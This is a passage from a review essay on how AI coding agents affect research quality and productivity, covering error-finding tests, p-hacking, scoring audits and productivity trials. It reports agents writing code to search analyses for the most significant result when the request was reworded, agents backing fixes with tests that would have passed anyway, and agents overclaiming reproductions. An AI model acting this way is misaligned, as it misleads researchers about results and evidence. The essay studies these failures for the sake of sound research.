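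Sun and colleagues make a similar distinction, sorting failures by what it takes to fix them. They found that a better prompt was enough to stop agents from checking too late, and that a second agent could catch implementation drift by comparing the code with the plan. For unequal comparisons, outdated libraries and scattered files, a person had to supply a rule but could reuse the same wording each time. When an agent lost track of earlier decisions, a person had to write a new correction for each case.

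This is encouraging for a researcher who supervises one project, because many of the rules are short. In the robot-arm example, the researcher could tell the agent to rerun the baseline with the same step limit, number of attempts and data preparation as the new method. That takes a minute to write and could save weeks of work on a false result. But the agent may not follow the rule. Trehan and Chopra's agents went back to the old libraries even when their instructions said not to. The researcher still has to check the code or the logs to confirm that both methods ran with the same settings.

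## Tests of whether errors are found

A researcher who reads an agent's code to confirm that two methods ran with the same settings can still miss the line where they differ. People and models vary in how well they check work, and the simplest way to measure this is to give them work with known errors and count how many they find.

### Replication teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested this with 288 researchers at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. They randomly sorted the researchers into 103 teams of about three, then randomly assigned each team one of three ways of working. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code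 or data themselves, though they could ask for summaries and run its code on their own computers.

Each team got a published social science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks. The organisers already knew of errors in the code and had not made them public, so the teams could not look them up. They counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims, for example by changing the outcome variable.

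| Average result | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on most tasks but found fewer than half as many major errors. The p-value for that difference is 0.006 with statistical controls and 0.049 without them. Much of the human-only advantage came from teams using the statistics program Stata, so the evidence that ChatGPT made people worse at finding major errors is moderate at best. Of the errors the organisers already knew about, the share missed by the AI-assisted teams was 4 percentage points higher than the share missed by the human-only teams,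 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All the teams missed most of those errors, about 85% on average. The estimated differences between groups imply that human-only teams missed roughly 78% and AI-led teams roughly 93%. A careful reading by several researchers is evidently a much weaker check than it sounds, at least when they have one day and did not write the code.

In later discussion groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. The table shows no speedup, but only 11 AI-assisted participants joined the groups, and ChatGPT may have helped with small tasks without reducing the total time.

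These teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window, and some AI-led teams struggled because the material did not fit in the model's context. Agents are now far better at reproducing results. Alizadeh et al. tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 social science reproduction tasks, and Vaughan (2026), in *SocSci-Repro-Bench*, reports their scores as 93.4% and 62.1%. But the tasks don't require an agent to find mistakes in the original code. Brodeur and colleagues do not appear to have published a later round, so we don't know whether a team with a current agent would find more major errors than a team without one.

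### Tests that would have passed anyway

Agents usually support their work by running a test and reporting that it passed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often such a test was related to the bug the agent was fixing. In their example, a program formats dates incorrectly because it mishandles regional settings. An agent edits the program and then tests whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit.

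Xu and Wu saved the state of the code whenever an agent ran a test, then reran that test on three versions: the original buggy code, the agent's version, and the developers' own fix. A test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the other two gives evidence about the bug. One that already passes on the buggy code can show at most that the agent hasn't broken something else.

They applied this to 643 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks. Of the 2,548 passing tests they could compare, 46% gave no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. Without extra feedback, the agent submitted a fix supported only by such tests in 23.8% of attempts.

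Some agents received a message when their test also passed on the buggy code, while others got only a general reminder to reconsider their evidence. With the specific message, the share of poorly supported fixes fell from 23.8% to roughly 12%. This was 7.8 points more than the reminder achieved, so the reminder accounts for about a third of the drop. Rerunning the tests took a median of 11 seconds per attempt. On a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder alone reduced the share by a similar amount, and the specific message had no detectable further effect.

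The agents did not fix noticeably more bugs as a result. The main benefit is that people reading the test results have better reason to trust a pass.

A researcher who has no known bug to test with can plant one. If the analysis depends on merging two tables, the researcher can shift one table by a row and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, they don't check the merge. In Schwartz's physics project, asking Claude to check a formula with a deliberately wrong coefficient might have exposed its false confirmations, if it had "confirmed" that formula too.

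### Models' estimates of their own success

Checking would take less time if a researcher could look only at the work a model was unsure about. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of success, then compared the estimates with the results.

On 1,140 short Python tasks, every model overestimated its success rate, though most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. On longer repair tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked the models for a new estimate after every action. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start.

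In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine coding jobs in a row, which it could accept or decline. It earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all the jobs and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and did better, mainly because it became more cautious, though it got no better at recognising which jobs it could do.

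The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. On the short tasks, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, so current models may be better. But the agents in *RECLAIM*, tested in 2026, still claimed far more reproductions overall than the grader confirmed.

A model's confidence is therefore more useful for deciding what to check first than for deciding what to skip. Suppose 20 of 100 analyses are wrong, and a model marks 30 as doubtful, including 12 of the wrong ones. Checking those 30 would find about twice as many errors as checking 30 at random, which would find about 6. But 8 wrong analyses would remain among the 70 the model was confident about.

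### Asking for a significant result

An agent can also produce a misleading result with correct code if it tries many analyses and reports only the most favourable one, which statisticians call p-hacking. A result is conventionally "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. That interpretation is wrong if someone chose the analysis because its p-value was low.

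Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would p-hack on request. They ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published papers that had found no effect. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a program for studying the practice, both agents refused an explicit request for significant results and called it misconduct, but complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, to be found by trying alternative approaches and reporting the most significant result. The agents wrote code that tried the possible settings and ranked the results by significance.

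*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) tested a less extreme instruction on a question about immigration and social policy. Claude Code and Codex had to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result that best fitted the hypothesis. The estimates did not change much. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, but both changes could be due to chance. For Codex, the share that was significant in the opposite direction fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, but this drop is also uncertain because there were only 20 runs per group.

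The conclusions were less stable. Claude Code's verdicts moved towards the hypothesis even though its estimates hardly did. Codex more often used rules that accepted the hypothesis if either of two measures of immigration gave a significant result, in 5 of 20 runs instead of 1. This fits Pepinsky's hunch that an agent's interpretation may follow the wording of the prompt. These results are also a good reason to read the table of estimates before the agent's summary of it, and to decide beforehand what would count as support.

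### When more analyses help

A researcher can get a misleading result this way without meaning to. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code tested every pair of variables and reported that people with more education did fewer leisure activities each month, with p = 0.019. If the dataset had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs. In 45 independent tests of pure noise, the smallest p-value would be 0.022 on average, so the reported pattern would be about what we'd expect if no variables were related.

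*p-hacking-skills* includes a larger example, with invented data in which the true effect is zero. Of the 25,920 defensible ways to analyse the data, 1,268 (4.9%) give a significant result, close to the 5% expected by chance. The lowest p-value is 0.001. But when the program repeated the whole search on 200 other datasets with no effect, it found a result at least that significant in 64% of them, so the p-value adjusted for the search is about 0.64.

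More realistic searches, which start from a sensible analysis and stop at the first significant result, found one in 33% to 97% of datasets with no effect, depending on the type of study. The median search took about a second or less. Before agents, the effort of writing each variation of an analysis limited how many a researcher would try.

Some of the remedies also take little effort. A researcher can let the agent search freely in one part of the data, then run the chosen analysis once on the rest. In a simulation of a two-stage study, the program continued to the second stage only if the first gave p < 0.10. Reporting the second stage alone gave false positives 5% of the time, the intended rate. Combining the two stages raised the rate to 17%, and reporting whichever looked better raised it to 58%. Splitting the data makes each part smaller, so a real but modest effect is easier to miss.

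*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a method for use after an agent has already searched through possible analyses. A researcher can reset an agent so that it has no memory of its earlier work, which is impossible with a human analyst. The method therefore reruns the agent on many resampled versions of the data to estimate how much its choice of analysis depended on the results, then uses that estimate to correct the p-value. The researcher needs the agent's full setup and has to pay for all the extra runs. Rerunning the agent can't reproduce any choices that a person made along the way.

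Researchers sometimes use a language model to produce the data itself, for instance by sorting thousands of survey answers into categories. They could then keep adjusting the prompt until the categories gave a significant result. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest publishing the full plan in advance, with a list of eligible future models, and running it on the first one that comes out. Researchers can't tune the prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet, but they have to wait for its release, and the prompt may work less well on it.

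Robustness checks are useful when they address a specific doubt and the researcher reports all of them. Straus's two ways of classifying California counties and Cohen's comparison of the mean with the median are good examples.

A large batch of checks without such a reason is hard to interpret. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica, a researcher writing on a statistics blog, describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her papers and vary the main analysis choices. This was much faster than doing it by hand or asking a graduate student. But Claude Code summarised the results by counting how many versions gave significant results. Jessica objects that the versions are not a random sample of anything, so the count has no clear meaning.

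The versions also use the same data. If an outcome variable is wrong, 50 analyses of it can all agree and still be wrong, and their agreement may make the researcher more confident than a single analysis would.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

The same difficulty arises when a researcher asks a second model to check the first. If each misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation r, then both miss it with probability

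p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both miss the error if they are independent. The second is the extra chance from their tendency to miss the same things. With p = 0.2, both miss 4% of errors if r = 0, 12% if r = 0.5, and 20% if r = 1, when the second checker catches nothing the first missed. At r = 0.5, three times as many errors get through as a researcher would expect if they assumed the models were independent.

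Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may make the same errors about a method. They can also make the same error because the researcher gave them the same misleading notes. In Schwartz's project, Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed some of the same terms.

Two checkers who never communicate and have entirely different training will still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. For example, if three-quarters of the errors are easy, and each checker misses 5% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, then each misses 20% overall. But about 11% of the errors get past both checkers, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.42 between their misses.

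Good measurements of r, the correlation between two models' misses, are hard to find for research code, but a researcher can estimate it roughly by planting errors. If there are 50 planted errors and each model misses 10, both would miss about 2 of the same errors if their misses were independent. If they share 6 misses instead, r is 0.5. An estimate based on 50 errors is imprecise, and planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but using this estimate is better than assuming that r is zero.

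Adding checkers also adds false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly object to 10% of correct analyses, independently of each other, at least one of them will object to 19% of those analyses. Someone has to investigate each objection.

A different kind of check, such as the numerical evaluation of Schwartz's integrals, will often find more errors than having another model read the same code. For a statistical analysis, the researcher can give a second agent the question and the raw data but not the first agent's code or result.

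Two separate analyses can disagree even if neither contains a mistake. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had many AI analysts test one hypothesis on the same dataset, varying the model and the wording of the prompt. The analysts made different choices and reached conflicting conclusions, much as teams of human researchers do. When Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the analyses in social science papers, some failures came from the agents and others from papers that left out necessary details. A disagreement therefore shows the researcher where to look, but finding the cause can take much longer than running the second analysis.

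### Five scoring errors in one project

*What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, September 2026) is useful because its author disclosed the errors that he and his tools made. He tested models that answer questions about images, and the results depended largely on how the questions described the possible answers. One small model correctly chose an object's location 68.5% of the time when the options were in English, but only 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates.

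Frontera Del Valle designed the experiments and used AI tools, mainly Claude Code, for most of the coding. Five times, a model seemed to be guessing when it was answering correctly or had not had room to answer.

- The scoring program looked for the word "green" in lower case, but the model wrote it with a capital letter and a space in front.
- For two models, the program read only the first token (the small unit of text in which a model writes), and every numbered answer began with the same one.
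- The answer key was wrong for 7 of the 24 test colours. It called a colour yellow, for example, when the model reasonably called it brown.
- One part of the program numbered the options in their shuffled order and another in their original order. Four models scored at chance as a result, which looked like four weak models.
- A limit of eight tokens cut off a model's output before it reached the answer, so all of its first ten replies were empty.

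According to the paper's statement on AI use, the audits that Frontera Del Valle required caught these errors. In the fuller account, none of the errors was visible from the score, and all of them were found when someone looked at what the model had written. The automatic audits now check for several of these faults, but some of those checks may have been added after the errors occurred.

Frontera Del Valle's procedure combines several kinds of check. He does not report how long they took, so the table's estimates of time are rough.

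| Check | What it catches | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read raw outputs next to their scores | Wrong formats, cut-off answers, a faulty answer key | Rare faults | Minutes for a few dozen outputs |
| Run a case with a known answer | Code that gets that case wrong | Faults that don't affect the case | Some thought to design, little to rerun |
| Shuffle the correct answers and require a score at chance | High scores that don't depend on the right answers | Faults that only lower the score | One extra run |
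| Fix hypotheses and exclusions before writing the code | Choices made to suit the results | A poor plan | Planning time, and failed predictions to report |
| Recompute every reported number from the raw records | Copying mistakes, outdated or invented figures | Mistakes in the records or the formula | A script and complete records |

No single check would have caught all five errors. The shuffling test would have missed the mismatched numbering, because the scores were already at chance. Giving the scorer perfect answers would have exposed that fault, because they should have scored 100%. But perfect answers copied from the faulty colour key would also have scored 100%, so finding the error in the key required someone to compare it with the colours.

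Frontera Del Valle recorded his predictions and exclusions before writing the corresponding code, and reported two predictions that failed. Recording them in advance makes it harder to explain away or quietly drop an unwelcome result, but it can't find a bug. The recomputation is unusually strict because a script confirms that every decimal in the manuscript appears in the analysis output, but it can't show that a number is the right one for the question being studied.

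A researcher who reads a small sample of outputs will probably find common scoring errors but miss rare ones. The wrong colour key affected 29% of the test colours, so ten randomly chosen outputs would include at least one affected colour about 97% of the time. If a fault affected 1% of outputs, ten would include an affected one less than 10% of the time, and the researcher would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

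Frontera Del Valle found all five errors after a model got a suspiciously low score. An error that raised a score, as in Agon's robotics project, would have given him less reason to look. A researcher who reads raw outputs only after a disappointing result will tend to remove the errors that hurt the hypothesis and keep those that help it, so it is worth reading just as many outputs after a good result.

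## Whether access to a coding agent leads to more finished research

Reading raw outputs and rerunning baselines uses up some of the time that a coding agent saves. To test whether researchers still finish more work, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers gave some social scientists free access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group, in a study Anthropic published in December 2026. After six months, the researchers with free access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

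### How the trial worked

*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) reports the main figures from the working paper. Starting in March 2026, the team recruited 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. Of these, 248 already used coding agents, so the team followed them separately. It randomly chose 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of Claude Max, a subscription worth about $200 that includes Claude Code. The remaining 560 got no subscription but could still buy one.

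At the start, Lyttelton and Wilmers asked each participant to share an empirical paper from the previous six months. They sent follow-up surveys after three and six months, and 82% of the treated group and 79% of the control group answered the six-month survey. The team had registered its outcomes in advance.

The participants were not a representative sample. According to Anthropic's report on the first survey, economists, political scientists and sociologists each made up about a fifth of the group. All had responded to an invitation that mentioned Claude Max, so they may have been more curious about AI than their colleagues. However, they resembled an earlier group that had received a more general invitation.

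The free subscription changed what people did, though not by a huge amount.

| Measure | Given Claude Code | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Used AI for analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Used AI for robustness checks | 39% | 28% |
| Paid for Claude Max after the free months | 31% | 14% |

If the first three rows come from the final survey, the gap is a little over 3 standard errors for robustness checks and about 2 for analysis, so the analysis gap is less certain.

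The estimated effect on papers submitted or posted was a 3.5% increase, with a confidence interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. The data are therefore compatible with a small fall in papers or with a rise as large as the one in projects. If this is the usual 95% interval, a trial of this size would reliably detect (four times out of five) only an increase of about 15% or more. "No more papers" is a fair description of the result, but the result does not show that the tool has no effect.

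Claude Opus 5.5 also graded participants' papers on six aspects of quality, and the two groups scored about the same. But a model may give higher grades to text that a related model helped to write, which would favour the treated group and could hide a slight fall in quality.

The researchers reported their own counts of projects and papers, and they all knew whether they had received the subscription. Those who received the $200 gift may have been more generous about what they counted as a new project. Submitted papers are harder to overcount, which could explain part of the difference between the two results.

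### Being offered a tool and using it

The trial measured the effect of giving people access, which is smaller than the effect of using the tool because some people who get a subscription hardly use it and some people in the control group find a similar tool on their own.

Suppose each group has 100 researchers, and each researcher writes 1 paper without the agent or 1.2 with it. If 50 people in the treated group use the agent, that group writes 50 × 1.2 + 50 × 1 = 110 papers. If 20 people in the control group also use it, that group writes 20 × 1.2 + 80 × 1 = 104. Offering the agent has then raised the treated group's output by less than 6%, even though using it raises a person's output by 20%.

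To work backwards, we divide the extra papers by the extra users:

effect of use = effect of the offer / (share using it in the treated group − share using it in the control group).

Here that is 0.06/(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.2 papers per person, which is the right answer. The calculation assumes that the offer affected output only by changing who used the agent. It would be wrong if, for example, people who would have bought the subscription anyway used it much more because it was free. It also assumes that the offer didn't put anyone off using the agent. Even then, the answer applies only to people who used the agent because of the offer. The effect might be larger for enthusiasts who would have paid for it and smaller for people who didn't use it even when it was offered free.

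If the real offer raised use by 30 percentage points, as in this example, the 3.5% estimate would become about 12% for those who took up the agent because of the offer, with an interval from about −21% to +48%. The trial therefore cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter a great deal to a researcher.

For projects, the largest gap among the three rows on AI use is 11 points, and the same arithmetic (14% divided by 0.11) gives 127%. If only those extra AI users had changed their behaviour, they would have had to start more than twice as many projects as before, which seems unlikely. More probably, many participants were already using a chatbot for these tasks and switched to the agent. A question about whether they used "AI" would not show that switch. Luck and generous counting may also account for some of the 14%.

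### Why the extra projects might not have become papers

The simplest explanation is that six months is too short. A project started in March may well not be ready to submit by September, so the papers in the final survey would mostly come from work already under way. The agent could speed up only the remaining work on those projects, such as the last robustness checks. If so, the extra projects should lead to papers later.

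A longer study would help, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, lists a 24-month trial that will count papers submitted and published. The trial gives PhD students and junior female economists a set of AI tools for developing research. The control group gets feedback from a general-purpose AI, so the trial will measure what the specialised tools add rather than what researchers gain from having AI at all.

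Another possibility is that the subscription did not change people's work enough. The free access lasted two of the six months, and 14% of the control group later paid for Claude Max themselves. Among everyone surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. A longer trial would give projects more time to become papers, but it would be harder to interpret because more of the control group could start using coding agents in the meantime.

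The most important explanation for research as a whole is a bottleneck after the analysis. Faster coding doesn't speed up deciding what the results mean, writing the paper or satisfying the co-authors. A researcher who can write up only three projects a year but now starts five instead of four will produce the same number of papers and leave more projects unfinished.

The extra projects may also have been different from the old ones. If an agent lets a researcher try an idea in an afternoon, the researcher may count as a project something that previously would have stayed a note in a file. More of these projects will fail, and the researcher will be right to drop them. Learning quickly that an idea doesn't work is useful, but that benefit would not show up in a count of papers.

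Later surveys could distinguish between these explanations. If the trial was too short, the number of papers should rise after a year or two. If there is a bottleneck, more projects should get stuck after the analysis. If projects have become easier to start, researchers should abandon more of them. For now, the trial is compatible with all three explanations, and the best evidence for a bottleneck comes from programming.

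### Researchers who adopted agents on their own

The 248 researchers who already used coding agents looked more successful than those who didn't. Faisal reports that they started 24% more projects and posted 27% more papers. Their work also scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on quality, roughly the difference between the 50th and 61st percentiles.

This comparison cannot show that the agents caused the difference. Suppose half the researchers in a field write three papers a year, half write one, and an agent has no effect on either group. If 30% of the productive half adopt it and 15% of the others do, adopters will average 2.33 papers and non-adopters 1.90. The adopters will appear 23% more productive because more of them were already productive. Adopters might also have more money, more assistants or questions that are easier to study with existing data.

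Following the same people over time partly solves this problem. Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) matched social and behavioural scientists who had adopted generative AI with similar ones who had not, and compared how their output changed. Adopters published considerably more papers afterwards. This method accounts for fixed differences between researchers, such as talent or a permanent post at a rich university, but not for changes that happen at about the same time as adoption. For example, a researcher who finishes a heavy year of teaching may both try new tools and write more papers.

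The trial doesn't show that selection explains all of the adopters' advantage, either. If using an agent raised output by 27%, and the offer raised use by the 30 percentage points assumed earlier, the treated group would have written about 8% more papers than the control group, which is well inside the trial's interval.

### METR's trials with programmers

Programmers have used coding agents for longer than researchers have, and their work leaves better records. In the best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result is of little use for judging current tools,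 but it is a good reason to be careful with self-reported time savings.

METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, finds speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% for the whole sample.

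METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher because many developers refused to work without AI. Becker and colleagues also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who was willing to sign up. Developers' choice of which tasks to submit can also bias the estimate. If a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest, the average saving is 25%. But a developer who can't bear to do the first kind by hand may submit only the second kind, and the measured saving will then be zero.

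Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers avoided this difficulty by letting the control group use whatever tools it wanted, so nobody had to give up AI to take part. But this also made the two groups work more alike. Neither design is clearly better, and both will probably understate the benefit as more people come to depend on the tools.

### More code without as many releases

A trial of short tasks can't show whether the saved time leads to finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines this by following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones, before and after adoption.

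The study measured activity in commits, which are saved changes to the code. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers produced only about 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

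Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by how poorly AI substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Roughly speaking, if AI work became 10% cheaper relative to human work, producers would increase the ratio of AI work to human work by only about 2.5%, because they still need both. A standard formula with this elasticity, giving AI work A and human work H equal weight and setting both to 1 at the start, is

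output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI work (A) rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human work (H) stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by 26%. We chose equal weights for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases. To get much more output in this model, people have to put in more work too, or use their time better.

In Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms, developers wrote 30% more lines of code after their firms adopted coding agents. They also submitted 23% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. But the number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%, which suggests that the bottleneck comes after the code is written. They count a firm as treated when it adopts the tools, even if many of its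 developers don't use them, and they suggest this is why their estimates for code are lower than other researchers'. The social science trial had the same gap between being offered a tool and using it.

Review seems to have been the bottleneck. Pull requests took 49% longer to review, and reviewers sent nearly twice as many back for changes, although they were no larger, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the study. The agents' code may have needed more repair. Some firms may also have become stricter, since one junior engineer described new approval rules after AI-written code caused outages.

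### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged per month within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limiting their use. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

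AI accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI use had raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. If researchers learn the same way, the social scientists may have needed more than two months with Claude Code to get the full benefit. But developers who were doing well may instead have used the tools more. Two other statistical methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

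In the study, early adopters were already nearly two standard deviations more productive than the other developers before they used AI, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, even though a public target encourages that. They were active about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The increase was larger for newer codebases (44%) than for those that predated 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). Managers gained the most (86%), perhaps because many had written little code before. A professor who no longer has time to program might benefit similarly, though nobody has tested this.

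The company avoided a review bottleneck partly by reviewing less. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, while automatic reviews became much more common. Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes later, which is reassuring, but people undo a change only if they notice a problem with it.

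These studies count work at different stages, so a doubling in one and a 30% rise in another do not contradict each other.

| Study | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Social science trial | 14% more projects started | 3.5% more papers (−6.4% to +14.5%) |
| Demirer and colleagues | 180% more commits | 30% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | 23% more pull requests | No significant rise in completed tasks |
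| He and colleagues | 46% more pull requests | Not measured |

Only the first row comes from a randomised trial, and its two estimates are too uncertain to show by themselves that the gain shrinks. A bottleneck is plausible because these estimates agree with the larger programming studies.

### Who reviews research code

Research teams often have no equivalent of the senior engineer who must approve every change to the code. In Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), *AI is writing more research code*, three World Bank staff ask who will review what the agents write. Agents scored 77% to 81% on the World Bank team's hiring test for research assistants, but their code was complex and it was hard to see why they had made particular analytical decisions. Singh and colleagues also cite a test of econometric tasks in which agents got 79% of the results right at first, and 97% when they could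 run and revise their own code.

An agent's work still needs review even if the agent scores high on such tasks. Claude Code reproduced the vote-by-mail study exactly, then applied an outdated rule to the new elections. If no reviewer is required, a research group can get past the bottleneck by not checking, and a count of finished papers would record the increase as a success. A careful group might use the saved hours for more robustness checks and finish no more papers than before. To tell the two apart, someone would have to audit a sample of papers from the treated and control groups, the way Straus audited the vote-by-mail study.

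## What usage records and surveys of scientists show

Paper counts don't show what scientists use the models for day to day. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a large study of how scientists use its products, combining usage records with a survey.

### Three companies and their users

Liao, Shan and Chatterji wrote the OpenAI study. Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and colleagues wrote Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026). Codreanu and colleagues wrote the third study, a collaboration between Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech.

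| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 207,049 sessions | 15 million interactions, before filtering for science |
| Products | ChatGPT and Codex | Claude and Claude Code | Gemini, including AI Mode in Google's search |
| People surveyed | 251 | 528 | 637 |

Each company was studying its own product. OpenAI employs Shan and Chatterji and pays Liao as a contractor, and 15 of the Google study's 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. Outsiders would have trouble doing this research, because only the companies hold the records.

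The samples differ a lot. The scientists in OpenAI's sample belong to a programme that gives academics free access to its best models, and they work in seven fields, from biology to mathematics, with no social science. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), the company received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 places and filled the first 10,000 by lottery. Everyone in the programme had asked for the tool. OpenAI could turn the lottery into a trial by also following the eligible applicants who lost.

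Anthropic's sample covers 34 fields, including medicine and the humanities, but only people on personal plans, so it leaves out researchers whose universities buy access for them. Anthropic's survey went mostly to life and health scientists who already used AI. Google's figure of 15 million interactions is the count before Codreanu and colleagues removed everything that wasn't scientific work, so it overstates how much more evidence Google has than the others.

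All three teams relied on automatic classification. OpenAI's researchers saw only the labels that a program had given each message. That protects unpublished work, but no person can check the labels, an objection that 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, relays from an article in Nature. Google filtered out private and educational use, then kept only occupations in which research is common, then picked out the scientific work within those.

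Anthropic's classifier first decided whether a session was research and then assigned it to one of 7,262 tasks. According to 박정환's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. It got the field right 83% of the time and the task 69%. The wording of the label had leaked into half of the transcripts, and task accuracy fell to 64% when these were excluded.

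Anthropic responds to this weakness by reporting that its main correlations changed by no more than 0.04 when it kept only the sessions the classifier was confident about. This is reassuring for broad patterns but less so for rare activities. If 2% of sessions are about ideas, and the classifier wrongly puts 2% of the others in that category, the reported share will be about 4%, twice the true figure.

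### What scientists ask for

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's research messages to OpenAI's products, and writing and communication made up 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). In Anthropic's records, data analysis came first. The table compares each activity's share of sessions with its share of research time.

| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
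|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The figures in the time column are less reliable than they look because they come from SciNet, a list of research tasks that Althoff and a colleague built with a language model and checked against papers and laboratory protocols. The column also leaves out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which by SciNet's estimate take up 63.4% of researchers' time.

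*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) classifies 42% of the Google interactions as data analysis and modelling and 14% as communication. Analysis is therefore the largest category in two of the studies and reading is the largest in the third, but we can't conclude that ChatGPT users read more and Gemini users calculate more. If a researcher pastes in a regression table and asks what it means, one classifier might reasonably label that reading and another analysis.

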